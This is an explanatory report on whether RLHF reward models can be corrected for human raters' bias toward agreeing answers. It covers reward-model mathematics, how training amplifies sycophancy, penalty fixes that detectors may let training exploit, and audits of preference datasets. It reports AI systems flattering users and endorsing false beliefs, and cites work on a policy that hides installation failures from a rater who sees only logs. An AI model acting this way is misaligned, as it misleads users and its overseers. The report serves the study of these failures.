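# Can reward models trained on human preferences be made robust to the human bias toward agreement?

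## How a reward model learns from human choices, and what agreement bias means

A reward model is a neural network that scores a chat assistant's answers. To train it, developers have people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the network learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

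People sometimes pick the answer that agrees with the user over the right one, and a reward model trained to predict their choices can learn the same habit. Agreement bias is a systematic preference for answers that endorse the user's stated or implied view, beyond what their merits warrant. It can lead to sycophancy, in which the assistant endorses a user's claim, choice or self-image when it should correct or qualify it.

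### One comparison, from prompt to score

Suppose a user writes that lightning never strikes the same place twice and asks whether the oak it hit last summer is therefore a safe place to wait out a storm. The belief is false, and acting on it would be dangerous.

The language model in training, known as the policy, writes two answers. Answer A compliments the user on thinking ahead and agrees that the oak is safe. Answer B explains that lightning can strike the same tree again and tells the user to get indoors. This is a mixed pair, meaning that one answer agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it.

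OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank answers. Customers had written most of the prompts, so the contractors had to infer what those customers wanted. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, and every pair counted as one comparison, so nine answers gave 36. When the criteria conflicted, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first during training. For the final evaluation, it asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, as Ouyang and colleagues admit, those were what they really cared about.

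In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest two reasons a rater might choose Answer A. The rater may know better but still find A kinder and more supportive, or may believe the saying about lightning and choose A because it matches that belief. Lambert also points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a choice shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the other one on the screen. If both answers had recommended the oak, one of them would still have gone into the training set as the preferred answer.

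To build the reward model, OpenAI took the fine-tuned language model, removed the last layer (the part that predicts the next word) and had the network put out a single number instead. Call that number r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results, links the scores to the choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

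Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Solving the formula for the score difference gives ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is A's win rate. If 60% of raters choose A, the difference is ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405. An even split gives 0, and a 90% win rate gives about 2.2. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference between them.

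Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each comparison is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Each comparison therefore pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, and the push is stronger the more the choice contradicts the current scores. If ten raters judge the oak pair and six choose A, six comparisons widen A's lead and four narrow it. The pushes cancel when the lead reaches 0.405.

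That calculation includes no facts about lightning. A reward model is trained to predict the raters' choices, and one that scores A above B by 0.405 predicts them perfectly. It also has to score answers that no rater saw, which it does by generalising from the features associated with preferred answers across the whole training set (33,000 prompts in OpenAI's case). Agreement with the user can be one of those features, so a habit that raters showed on one topic can affect scores on another.

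### Two ways to use the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. A developer draws N answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this method, which takes little compute, to compare how well different scoring rules pick good answers as N grows.

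Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left at that, the policy might drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R = r − β ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability that the policy in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Averaged over answers, this penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers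 close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

Both methods can turn a mild preference into a strong one, even when implemented correctly. Suppose a starting model writes only A or B, equally often, and the reward model scores A higher by 0.405. Best-of-4 returns A unless all four samples are B, so it returns A 94% of the time. The size of the lead doesn't matter here, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. It does matter in reinforcement learning, where perfect training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.405/β). At β = 1, the policy writes A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. At β = 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time.

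Optimisation pressure is how hard developers push the policy toward high reward. It increases with a larger N, a smaller β or longer training. Too much of it causes problems well beyond agreement. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising policies against one reward model under different penalties. Light pressure produced summaries that people liked better. Under heavier pressure, people liked the summaries less than expected from the reward model's scores, and eventually the scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

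### Bias in the choices, in the reward model and in the policy

Discussions of sycophancy often run three things together, and a remedy for one of them need not touch the others.

Raters' choices are biased toward agreement if, when only one answer in a pair agrees with the user, they choose that answer more often than its merits justify. The bias depends on the raters and the conditions they work in, and measuring its size requires audits of real preference data.

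Agreement bias in a reward model is usually measured by the reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting answers to the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the raters' tilt on mixed pairs determines whether this gap is positive. Real networks match their raters less closely, as Stiennon and colleagues found when studying length, a bias that is easier to measure. They had people improve summaries with small edits, then tested how often human judges and the reward model preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, the judges preferred it 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%, so the model favoured long summaries more than people did. A reward model could in principle also favour agreement more than its raters do, or less, so counting raters' choices cannot replace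 testing the trained model.

Sycophancy is a behaviour of the policy, and the reward model is only one of its causes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tracked sycophancy through the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, an assistant from the AI company Anthropic. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training also contribute.

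The same researchers give the clearest example of a policy that improves while its reward model stays biased. They drew up to 32 answers per prompt from an older Claude model and used Claude 2's reward model (which they call a preference model) to select the best. As the number of answers grew, the selected answers became less sycophantic in two ways. They gave way less often to a wrong answer the user had suggested, and they repeated a user's misattribution of a poem less often. But when Sharma and colleagues began each dialogue with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledged the request, the same reward model selected even less sycophantic answers, which shows that it had been passing over better answers without that exchange.

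In a harsher test, Sharma and colleagues instructed a policy to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers to each of a set of common misconceptions. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge that always ranked truthful answers first would still have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. Claude 2's reward model chose one about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available, but the reward model ranked a sycophantic one above it.

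The results are probably mixed because a reward model favours many qualities at once, including truth, and the net effect depends on which responses the policy produces and how the developer optimises. The assistant repeated users' misattributions less often under best-of-N sampling with this reward model, but more often as reinforcement learning with it progressed. Anyone who looks only at the assistant's behaviour can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much the reward model favours agreement.

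### When agreement is right

A second user writes that lightning can hit the same tree twice, and asks whether to go indoors. The assistant should say yes. Agreement is warranted here because the user's claim is correct. It is also warranted when the matter is the user's own preference, such as whether a poem should rhyme. The first user's claim about the oak needs correcting, so an assistant that endorses it is sycophantic. Yet the two agreeing answers may look much the same, including their warm tone.

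This is why a fix cannot simply penalize agreement. A reward model that did so would penalize the right answer to the second user, a failure known as over-correction. Shapira and colleagues address this by defining agreement and sycophancy separately. Their measure of agreement records only whether an answer endorses the user's stance, regardless of whether the stance is true, and they define sycophancy as agreement on prompts where the stance is false. Applying this definition requires someone to know which prompts those are. That is easy for a claim about lightning but may not be for a business plan, and a user who challenges an answer may know something that the model does not. Sharma and colleagues call the proper degree of deference to a challenge "a nuanced question" and leave it open.

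Factual agreement also differs from social validation, so a reward model could pass every factual test and still score praise too highly. An assistant can tell the first user that the oak is dangerous while praising their careful thinking, or say that the oak is safe without flattering them. Shapira and colleagues study the endorsement of false claims, but note that other researchers also count emotional validation, uncritical moral endorsement and undeserved praise as sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues use the broader definition. In one of their tests, they asked assistants to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, with or without a remark from the user such as "I wrote" or "I really like" the piece. The remark made the comments more positive, though the text had not changed. A poem has no correct answer, so a researcher can detect this kind of bias only by changing what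 the user reveals and keeping everything else the same.

### Where the worry came from, and the question it leaves

The concern was first about systems far more powerful than chatbots. In a 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are Saints who want to help, some are Schemers with their own plans, and some are Sycophants who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run. The child cannot tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. Cotra argued that human evaluators could end up in the same position. For example, an AI financial adviser that learns to seek their approval might put clients into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent.

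In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested the idea on existing models. According to Sharma and colleagues, Perez's team gave RLHF-trained models multiple-choice questions from users who first introduced themselves as holding some view, for instance in politics or philosophy, and the models' answers leaned toward that view. These were proof-of-concept tests with rather artificial users. Sharma and colleagues then tested five production assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on free-form tasks, found sycophancy in all of them, and looked for its source in the human choices. Those assistants are long obsolete, but the suspicion that sycophancy comes from human choices has lasted.

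One way to avoid agreement bias is to stop learning the reward from human choices. In programming or formal mathematics, a test suite or proof checker can supply the reward instead, and Shapira and colleagues read their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models. But much of what people ask an assistant to do can't be checked this way, which is why developers rely on human judgment. This report therefore asks whether developers can remove agreement bias while still learning the reward from human choices.

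Developers can try three kinds of fix. Better annotation protocols change who judges, what they see, what they are asked and when, so that fewer raters pick the agreeing answer when it isn't the better one. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote the prompt should be allowed to judge the answers. Reward decomposition splits the score into parts, so that developers can measure agreement separately from quality and penalise or remove it. In adversarial labelling, developers find or create comparisons in which the agreeing answer is worse and label them accordingly, so that the reward model is trained on many such cases.

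## Theory: when biased choices make agreement pay, and what can be corrected

The oak example had only two possible answers, and strong training turned a 60% preference for the agreeing one into agreement 98% of the time. A real policy can write countless answers to a prompt, and raters like some agreeing answers much better than others. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes sycophancy worse in this general case. They first take the reward as given and examine how training changes behaviour, then ask which human choices would produce such a reward.

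### From reward to behaviour

The penalised training objective from the previous section has an exact solution. Write k for 1/β, so that a larger k means more optimisation pressure. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for this quantity.) A perfectly trained policy gives each answer the probability

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × e^(k·r) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(k·r) over the starting model's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training in this idealised form never invents an answer. It only reweights answers that the starting model could already write.

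Now take any measurable feature of an answer and call it g. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. After training, the average of g equals the starting model's average of g × e^(k·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the average from before training leaves a covariance:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers with the feature carry more weight on average than answers without it. So training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the starting model's high-reward answers already show it more often than its answers overall. The same identity would hold for length or bullet points.

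For a yes-or-no feature such as agreement, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, m₁ is the average of e^(k·r) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. When pressure is low, e^(k·r) is close to 1 + k·r, and the change is roughly k·p(1 − p) times the reward gap. At low enough pressure, sycophancy therefore rises if the reward gap is positive and falls if it is negative.

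Suppose the starting model endorses the saying about lightning in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.405 above every correcting one. Since e^0.405 is 1.5, each unit of pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. At pressure 1 the odds go from 30:70 to 45:70, and the policy agrees 39% of the time. At pressure 5 it agrees 76.5% of the time. If the starting model had endorsed the saying in only one of a thousand answers, pressure 5 would have raised its rate of agreement to just 0.8%. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the starting model almost always corrects the saying, so earlier stages of training affect how much agreement grows even if the reward model stays the same.

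That example gives every answer within a group the same score. Real scores vary, so agreement can fall under high pressure even when agreeing answers score higher on average. In an example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer scores 1, 95% of correcting answers score 0, and the other 5% score 3. Agreeing answers then score 0.85 higher on average. Agreement rises from 30% to 37% at pressure 1 but drops to 13% at pressure 2, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the few corrections that score 3.

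The reversal helps here, but it can also do harm. A reward model might score corrections higher on average and still give enormous scores to a few very flattering answers, and strong training would then teach the model to produce those answers.

For best-of-N, the identity becomes change in behaviour = N·Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer outscores the other N − 1 draws with probability U^(N−1), so for N = 4 an answer at the median outscores the other three one time in eight, and an answer at the 90th percentile does so 73% of the time. Unlike the formula for reinforcement learning, this one describes the real procedure exactly, provided that the top score is never tied. In the worked example, best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer 76% of the time, so it does about as much damage as training at pressure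 5.

### From choices to reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to one number, which they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. It is the average over mixed pairs of the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a rater picks the agreeing answer. The average weights each answer by how often the starting model writes it.

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, this statistic equals the reward gap. With unlimited data and no restriction on its scores, the best-fitting reward model reproduces every win rate, so its score difference on each pair equals that pair's log-odds. Averaging these differences over all mixed pairs gives the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones, which is the reward gap. A 60% win rate in every mixed pair therefore produces the example's gap of 0.405.

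Balancing the topics in a dataset doesn't help, because the statistic concerns agreement with whatever the user believes. If half the users think that lightning never strikes twice and the other half think that it always does, raters who favour agreement will still bias the choices in both halves towards the user's belief, and the reward model can learn to score agreement more highly.

Nor do agreeing answers earn a higher average score just by winning most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers merely call the oak safe, and these win 60% of their mixed pairs. The tenth also suggests climbing it for the view, and wins 1%. Agreeing answers still win 54% of mixed pairs overall. The average log-odds, however, is

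0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.095

A heavy defeat here counts about eleven times as much in log-odds as a narrow win, so tallying wins on mixed pairs can give the wrong sign for the reward gap.

This reward model is still unsafe, although a developer who checked only the average gap would have passed it. Training against it soon removes the advice to climb the tree but keeps the other agreeing answers, which still outscore every correction. At pressure 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37% even though the average gap is negative. Agreement falls only at pressures below about 0.1. Best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer 72% of the time.

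All of this assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but people follow it only approximately. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two departures: raters differ from one another, and their choices can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, when different qualities decide different comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this second kind. An agreeing answer beats a first correction 98% of the time, the first correction beats a second 94% of the time, and the second correction beats the agreeing answer 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. With a fourth answer added, the average log-odds on mixed pairs is +0.316, while the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.066.

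They also prove that the reward gap is at least the mixed-pair statistic minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting win rates on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. If these win rates lie between 10% and 90%, a tilt of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap if the average error is below 3.6 percentage points. With a larger error, the gap may still be positive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

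The theorems also make large idealisations by assuming unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can express any scores, and a policy that training optimises perfectly. A real reward model learns from finite data and may exaggerate what raters like, as happened with length. A real training run stops early and finds only some of the high-reward answers. The theorems therefore explain how a bias in raters' choices can reach the policy, but they cannot predict how sycophantic a particular assistant will be. Shapira and colleagues tested the link on public reward models and found positive gaps on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts with a false belief.

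### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

Suppose a developer can't fix the raters' choices and wants to keep everything else that the reward model has learned. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary trained policy, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Exactly one policy fits that description. The developer can produce it by training in the usual way with a corrected reward:

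r − λ·A, with λ = max(0, (1/k) ln(m₁ / m₀))

A is 1 if the answer endorses the user's belief and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies only to prompts where that belief is false. In the worked example, λ is 0.405 at every pressure. Subtracting it gives agreeing and correcting answers the same reward, and the policy goes back to agreeing 30% of the time.

When scores are uneven, the right penalty depends on the pressure. In the tree-climbing case, the penalty λ is 0.30 at pressure 1 and 0.38 at pressure 5, even though the average gap is negative and would suggest no penalty. Setting a separate λ for every prompt is also impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a second version with one λ for all false-belief prompts. This version keeps only the average rate of agreement at its old level, so sycophancy may still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

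The penalty prevents sycophancy from growing but does not remove the 30% that was there before. A developer could lower that level with a larger λ, but this would move the policy further than the theorem's minimal change.

The developer also has to know which beliefs are false. Suppose they apply the same penalty that worked on the false belief to every prompt, including ones where the user is right. Say the starting model agrees with a correct belief 70% of the time, and raters again prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of mixed pairs. Ordinary training at pressure 5 would raise agreement to 95%. With the penalty it stays at 70%, which is an over-correction because the assistant keeps contradicting people who are right.

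The detector that supplies A could be another language model used as a judge, a small classifier, or a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. None of these will be perfect, because an answer can endorse a belief through framing alone, and neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement. Training then exploits the mistakes the detector makes.

Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps because those answers discuss where to put the picnic blanket without ever calling the oak safe. They keep their lead of 0.405. At pressure 5, the true rate of agreement rises from 30% to 42%, while the rate measured by the detector falls from 27% to 23%. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty, but they note that Papadatos and Freedman had already lowered sycophancy under best-of-N with a penalty of the same form.

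### What choices alone cannot settle

The mixed-pair bias statistic measures how strongly raters prefer agreement to correction. Calling that preference a bias assumes that they ought to prefer the correction, an assumption that no amount of choice data can establish.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. In their set-up, a person has a reward function, which records what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's irrationality. An observer sees only the behaviour, but sees it in every possible situation, so more data would add nothing.

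Any reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, because some planner, however perverse, maps that reward function to exactly that behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person values nothing and acts for no reason, or that they value whatever they do. The behaviour also fits a person who has the opposite values and always pursues them backwards, and the program for this explanation is about as long as the one for the sensible explanation.

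They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. This claim is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, though nobody has managed to define what counts as reasonable.

Even without absurd explanations, at least two sensible ones fit the choices in the oak pair equally well. Suppose the score difference the reward model learns is the sum of what the rater values and a bias the rater would reject on reflection. One rater values truth, which puts the correction ahead by 1.0, but feels a pull of 1.405 toward agreeing with the user. Another has no bias and thinks the agreeing answer is better by 0.405. Both choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and so would a rater with any other combination of values and bias that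 adds up to 0.405 in its favor.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to give raters what they value. At pressure 5, training on the first rater's values alone would lower agreement from 30% to 0.3%, while training on the second rater's values would raise it to 76.5%.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting with great confidence. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, and she calls. Two opposite motives could explain her call. She may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will.

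People tell such motives apart every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which do not come from observation. They see no reason to despair, since a few modest assumptions might be enough to recover the rest from data.

### What breaks the tie

They remark in a footnote that, in practice, one could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand. Similarly, a developer could give raters questions with known answers. If raters know that lightning can strike twice and still pick the answer that denies it, ignorance can't be the reason. To call the remaining preference a bias, the developer must assume that the true answer is better whatever raters prefer, which few people would dispute for storm safety. Applying the result to questions nobody can check requires a stronger assumption, that raters lean toward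 agreement as much on those questions as on ones somebody can check.

A developer can also show raters the same two answers while randomising whether the user endorses the saying or states no view. The rater who values truth but feels a pull toward agreement would choose the false answer 27% of the time when the user states no view and 60% of the time when the user endorses the saying. A rater who believes the saying would choose the false answer equally often in both conditions. The experiment therefore distinguishes deference to the user from a shared misconception. This matters when choosing raters, because people who judge answers to their own prompts bring their own misconceptions, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such labelling produces more sycophantic reward models.

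Even a randomised experiment can't by itself distinguish bias from a sincere preference for agreement. An unbiased rater who sincerely values truth at 1.0 and agreement at 1.405 would choose exactly as the biased rater does in both conditions. Randomisation measures how much the user's stated opinion affects the rater's choice, but someone must still decide whether it should. That decision is easy for a claim about lightning, where the opinion shouldn't matter, but if the user has said that they like poems to rhyme, the opinion should affect the choice.

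Recording more about each choice can show what kind of disagreement lies behind it. An anonymous 60:40 split might mean that six raters in ten always pick A, that every rater picks A six times in ten, or that a fifth of raters prefer A and the rest have no preference but must choose. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that one-off anonymous choices reveal the average preference but cannot separate these cases. Asking the same rater again measures the lasting disagreement, and allowing raters to abstain measures how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues have so far checked this only on synthetic data. A developer who recorded both repeated choices and abstentions would know how many raters firmly prefer the agreeing answer, but not whether those raters are making a mistake.

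The remaining option is to model the rater. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes two extensions of the Bradley-Terry formula, Factor-BT and BARP, that include a term for rater bias. But such a term can capture differences between raters more easily than a bias they all share.

*BA-DPO* (2026), which studies training a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that a bias shared by all annotators can't be separated from the reward. Both depend only on the prompt and the answer, so the learned reward can absorb the bias completely. Suppose one rater's pull toward agreement is 1.205 and another's is 1.605. Comparing the raters shows that they differ by 0.4, but not that both lean toward agreement, so their average pull of 1.405 looks like part of what makes an answer good.

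Absolute judgments can supply a fixed point that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a reward model that estimates both the quality of an answer and how much opinions about it vary. Doubling both estimates leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale. Adding two anchors, which tie individual answers to fixed quality thresholds, can resolve this. But the anchors would need to come from outside the biased process, because raters who favor agreeable answers in comparisons could also rate them too highly in absolute terms.

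### When raters cannot check the answer

A third reading of the 0.405 is that the rater has good values and no bias toward the user, but holds a mistaken belief. Suppose the rater cares only about truth, and a true answer is worth 2 points more than a false one. If the rater thinks it 60% likely that lightning never strikes twice, the agreeing answer has an expected lead of 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 and wins about 60% of the time. Hiring more raters who share the belief would make the estimate of that win rate more precise but leave the reward model just as wrong.

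In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and chooses the option with the higher expected value under that belief. They prove that if each outcome always looks the same to the rater, ordinary RLHF with unlimited data rewards a policy for how good its work looks.

If the policy that looks best to the rater is not the truly best policy, it must do at least one of two things. It may make the rater overestimate its work more than the truly best policy would, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or it may give up real value to keep the rater from underestimating its work, which they call overjustification.

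In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant might never have tried to install it, or the installation might have failed and the assistant hid the failure. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, the policy that earns the most reward hides its failures. In another example, a suspicious rater leads the policy to print long logs that nobody wants to read, to prove that it did the work.

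Lang and colleagues do not study sycophancy. A rater who judges chat answers usually sees the whole text but often can't tell whether it is true. In those cases, an answer that matches the rater's existing beliefs will look good, and Lang and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect training to favour true answers over ones that only look good.

They then assume, unrealistically, that the developer knows exactly what the rater believes in every case. This is sometimes enough to recover the true values, but not always, because choices reveal only the average value of outcomes that look alike. Suppose an endorsement of a business plan reads the same whether the plan is sound or doomed, and the rater thinks the plan is 70% likely to be sound. If the rater's choices imply that the endorsement is worth 1 point on average, the rater might value it at 2 when the plan is sound and −1.33 when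 it is doomed. Values of 0 and 3.33 would lead to the same choices, but would make it better to endorse doomed plans than sound ones. Even unlimited comparisons between such endorsements would not show which pair of values is correct.

In a small simulation with synthetic raters, ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four cases. A version given the rater's beliefs found it in three, but Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck because the rater's choices did not determine the answer.

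They also prove that if no ambiguity of this kind remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. That is encouraging for developers, who will never know exactly what a rater believes. But real people don't hold a belief about every detail of a situation or compute expected values, and Lang and colleagues suggest it may be more practical to model what raters expect about the few features that matter to them.

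The alternative is to let raters see more. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing many cheap judgments based on partial information with a smaller number of expensive ones based on full information, or letting raters question the policy about what they can't observe. Questioning works only if the policy's answers can be trusted, and the problem of getting a model to accurately report the information it has is still unsolved.

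## Audits of human choices: how often the agreeing answer is preferred

The 60% win rate for the answer that calls the oak safe was invented. To measure real win rates, researchers take a published set of comparisons, label how far each answer agrees with the user, and count which answers won. The best-known audit dates from 2023. A larger one from 2026 also records whether the user was right, and the raters look much less biased in its results.

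### What raters rewarded in 2023

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or funnier. Two of the features measured agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, one for those the user had stated and one for those the user had only implied. Each feature took the value +1 or −1 depending on which answer GPT-4 chose, or 0 if it called a tie.

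They then fitted a logistic regression to the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is a feature label and each α is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the score difference computed from named features. The fit was Bayesian, with a prior assumption that every weight was close to zero, so larger weights required support from the data. A weight of 0.24, about the largest for any single feature, moves a win rate from 50% to 56%.

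The regression predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time on comparisons left out of the fit. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time, so the crude labels missed little that a large network could use.

Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred. It remained so when Sharma and colleagues left out a sixth of the data at a time, and when they removed other features from the regression one by one, although an authoritative tone predicted choices better in some of these runs. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

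In a mixed pair, the answer that calls the oak safe gains the weight for matching the user but loses the weight for truth. If the weights are equal, they cancel, and the predicted preference depends on the other features. So the regression shows that agreement helps an answer, other things being equal, but not how often people prefer a false agreeable answer to a true correction.

It also gives agreement a single weight, whether the user is right or wrong. Users are often right, so an answer that matches the user is more likely to be true. Because GPT-4's truth labels contain mistakes, some of the weight on agreement may reflect accuracy that the labels missed. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment on known misconceptions, but an audit of ordinary comparisons needs another way to tell when the user is wrong.

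### Grading agreement by whether the user is right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that a team at Meta built for such audits. The grader is a prompted language model that works in two steps. The main results use Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

The grader first identifies the claims in the user's message and labels each one valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable. The unverifiable label is for personal experience, such as a user's report that their boss yelled at them. The grader then sorts the answer's treatment of each claim into one of seven types, from strong challenge (0 points) to explicit validation (6 points). Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this the agreeability score.

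The verdict combines the two steps. An answer that fails to challenge a claim in need of correction counts as inappropriate agreement, and one that strongly challenges a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback. If the user makes several claims, the verdict reflects the most serious failure. The answer that calls the oak safe would score 6 and be flagged. Telling the second user that lightning can strike twice would also score 6 but would not be flagged.

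Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers by hand to check the grader's flag for inappropriate agreement. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275, or 92%. It flagged every answer that the majority flagged, plus 24 that the majority did not, so it is somewhat too strict. The three had discussed their own disagreements before settling on final labels, which makes the human labels look more consistent than independent ones would have. On 99 further cases where five experts had agreed on a verdict, the grader matched it 92 times.

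The same team built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 test messages, and used it to study how grading rubrics and user profiles affect assistants' answers. The audit of human choices didn't require it. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the messages in the voices of 953 fictional people. In one, a student has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic on campus housing and mental health, can't quite remember where it came from, and has three days left before the deadline.

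The messages cover five subject areas, seven kinds of pressure (including flattery and hostility), two levels of stakes and three levels of openness to criticism, for a total of 210 combinations. The pressure labels are rough. When two other language models classified a sample without access to the labels, both detected the intended tactic in 76% of messages, but both identified it as the main tactic in only 23%.

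A bigger problem for anyone testing a fix is that SycoDrift can't detect over-correction. None of its users makes a valid claim, so an assistant that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score for avoiding inappropriate agreement.

### Small margins, unevenly spread

Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited three datasets. The first, HH-RLHF, is the one Sharma and colleagues had used. The second, Chatbot Arena, is an open website where people question two models and vote for the better answer. The third, Community Alignment, was designed to capture differences in values and contains choices among four answers, made by annotators in five countries. After dropping conversations in which the user made no claim, the team had 18,060 comparisons from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Arena and 32,891 from Community Alignment. Each choice in Community Alignment yields three pairs.

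The main measure in these audits is a margin, calculated as the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
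| Contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Contested claims about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties reduce these margins. The two answers were equally agreeable in 40% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 52% in Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Where they differed, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is surprisingly close to the invented 60%, but it combines users who were right and users who were wrong.

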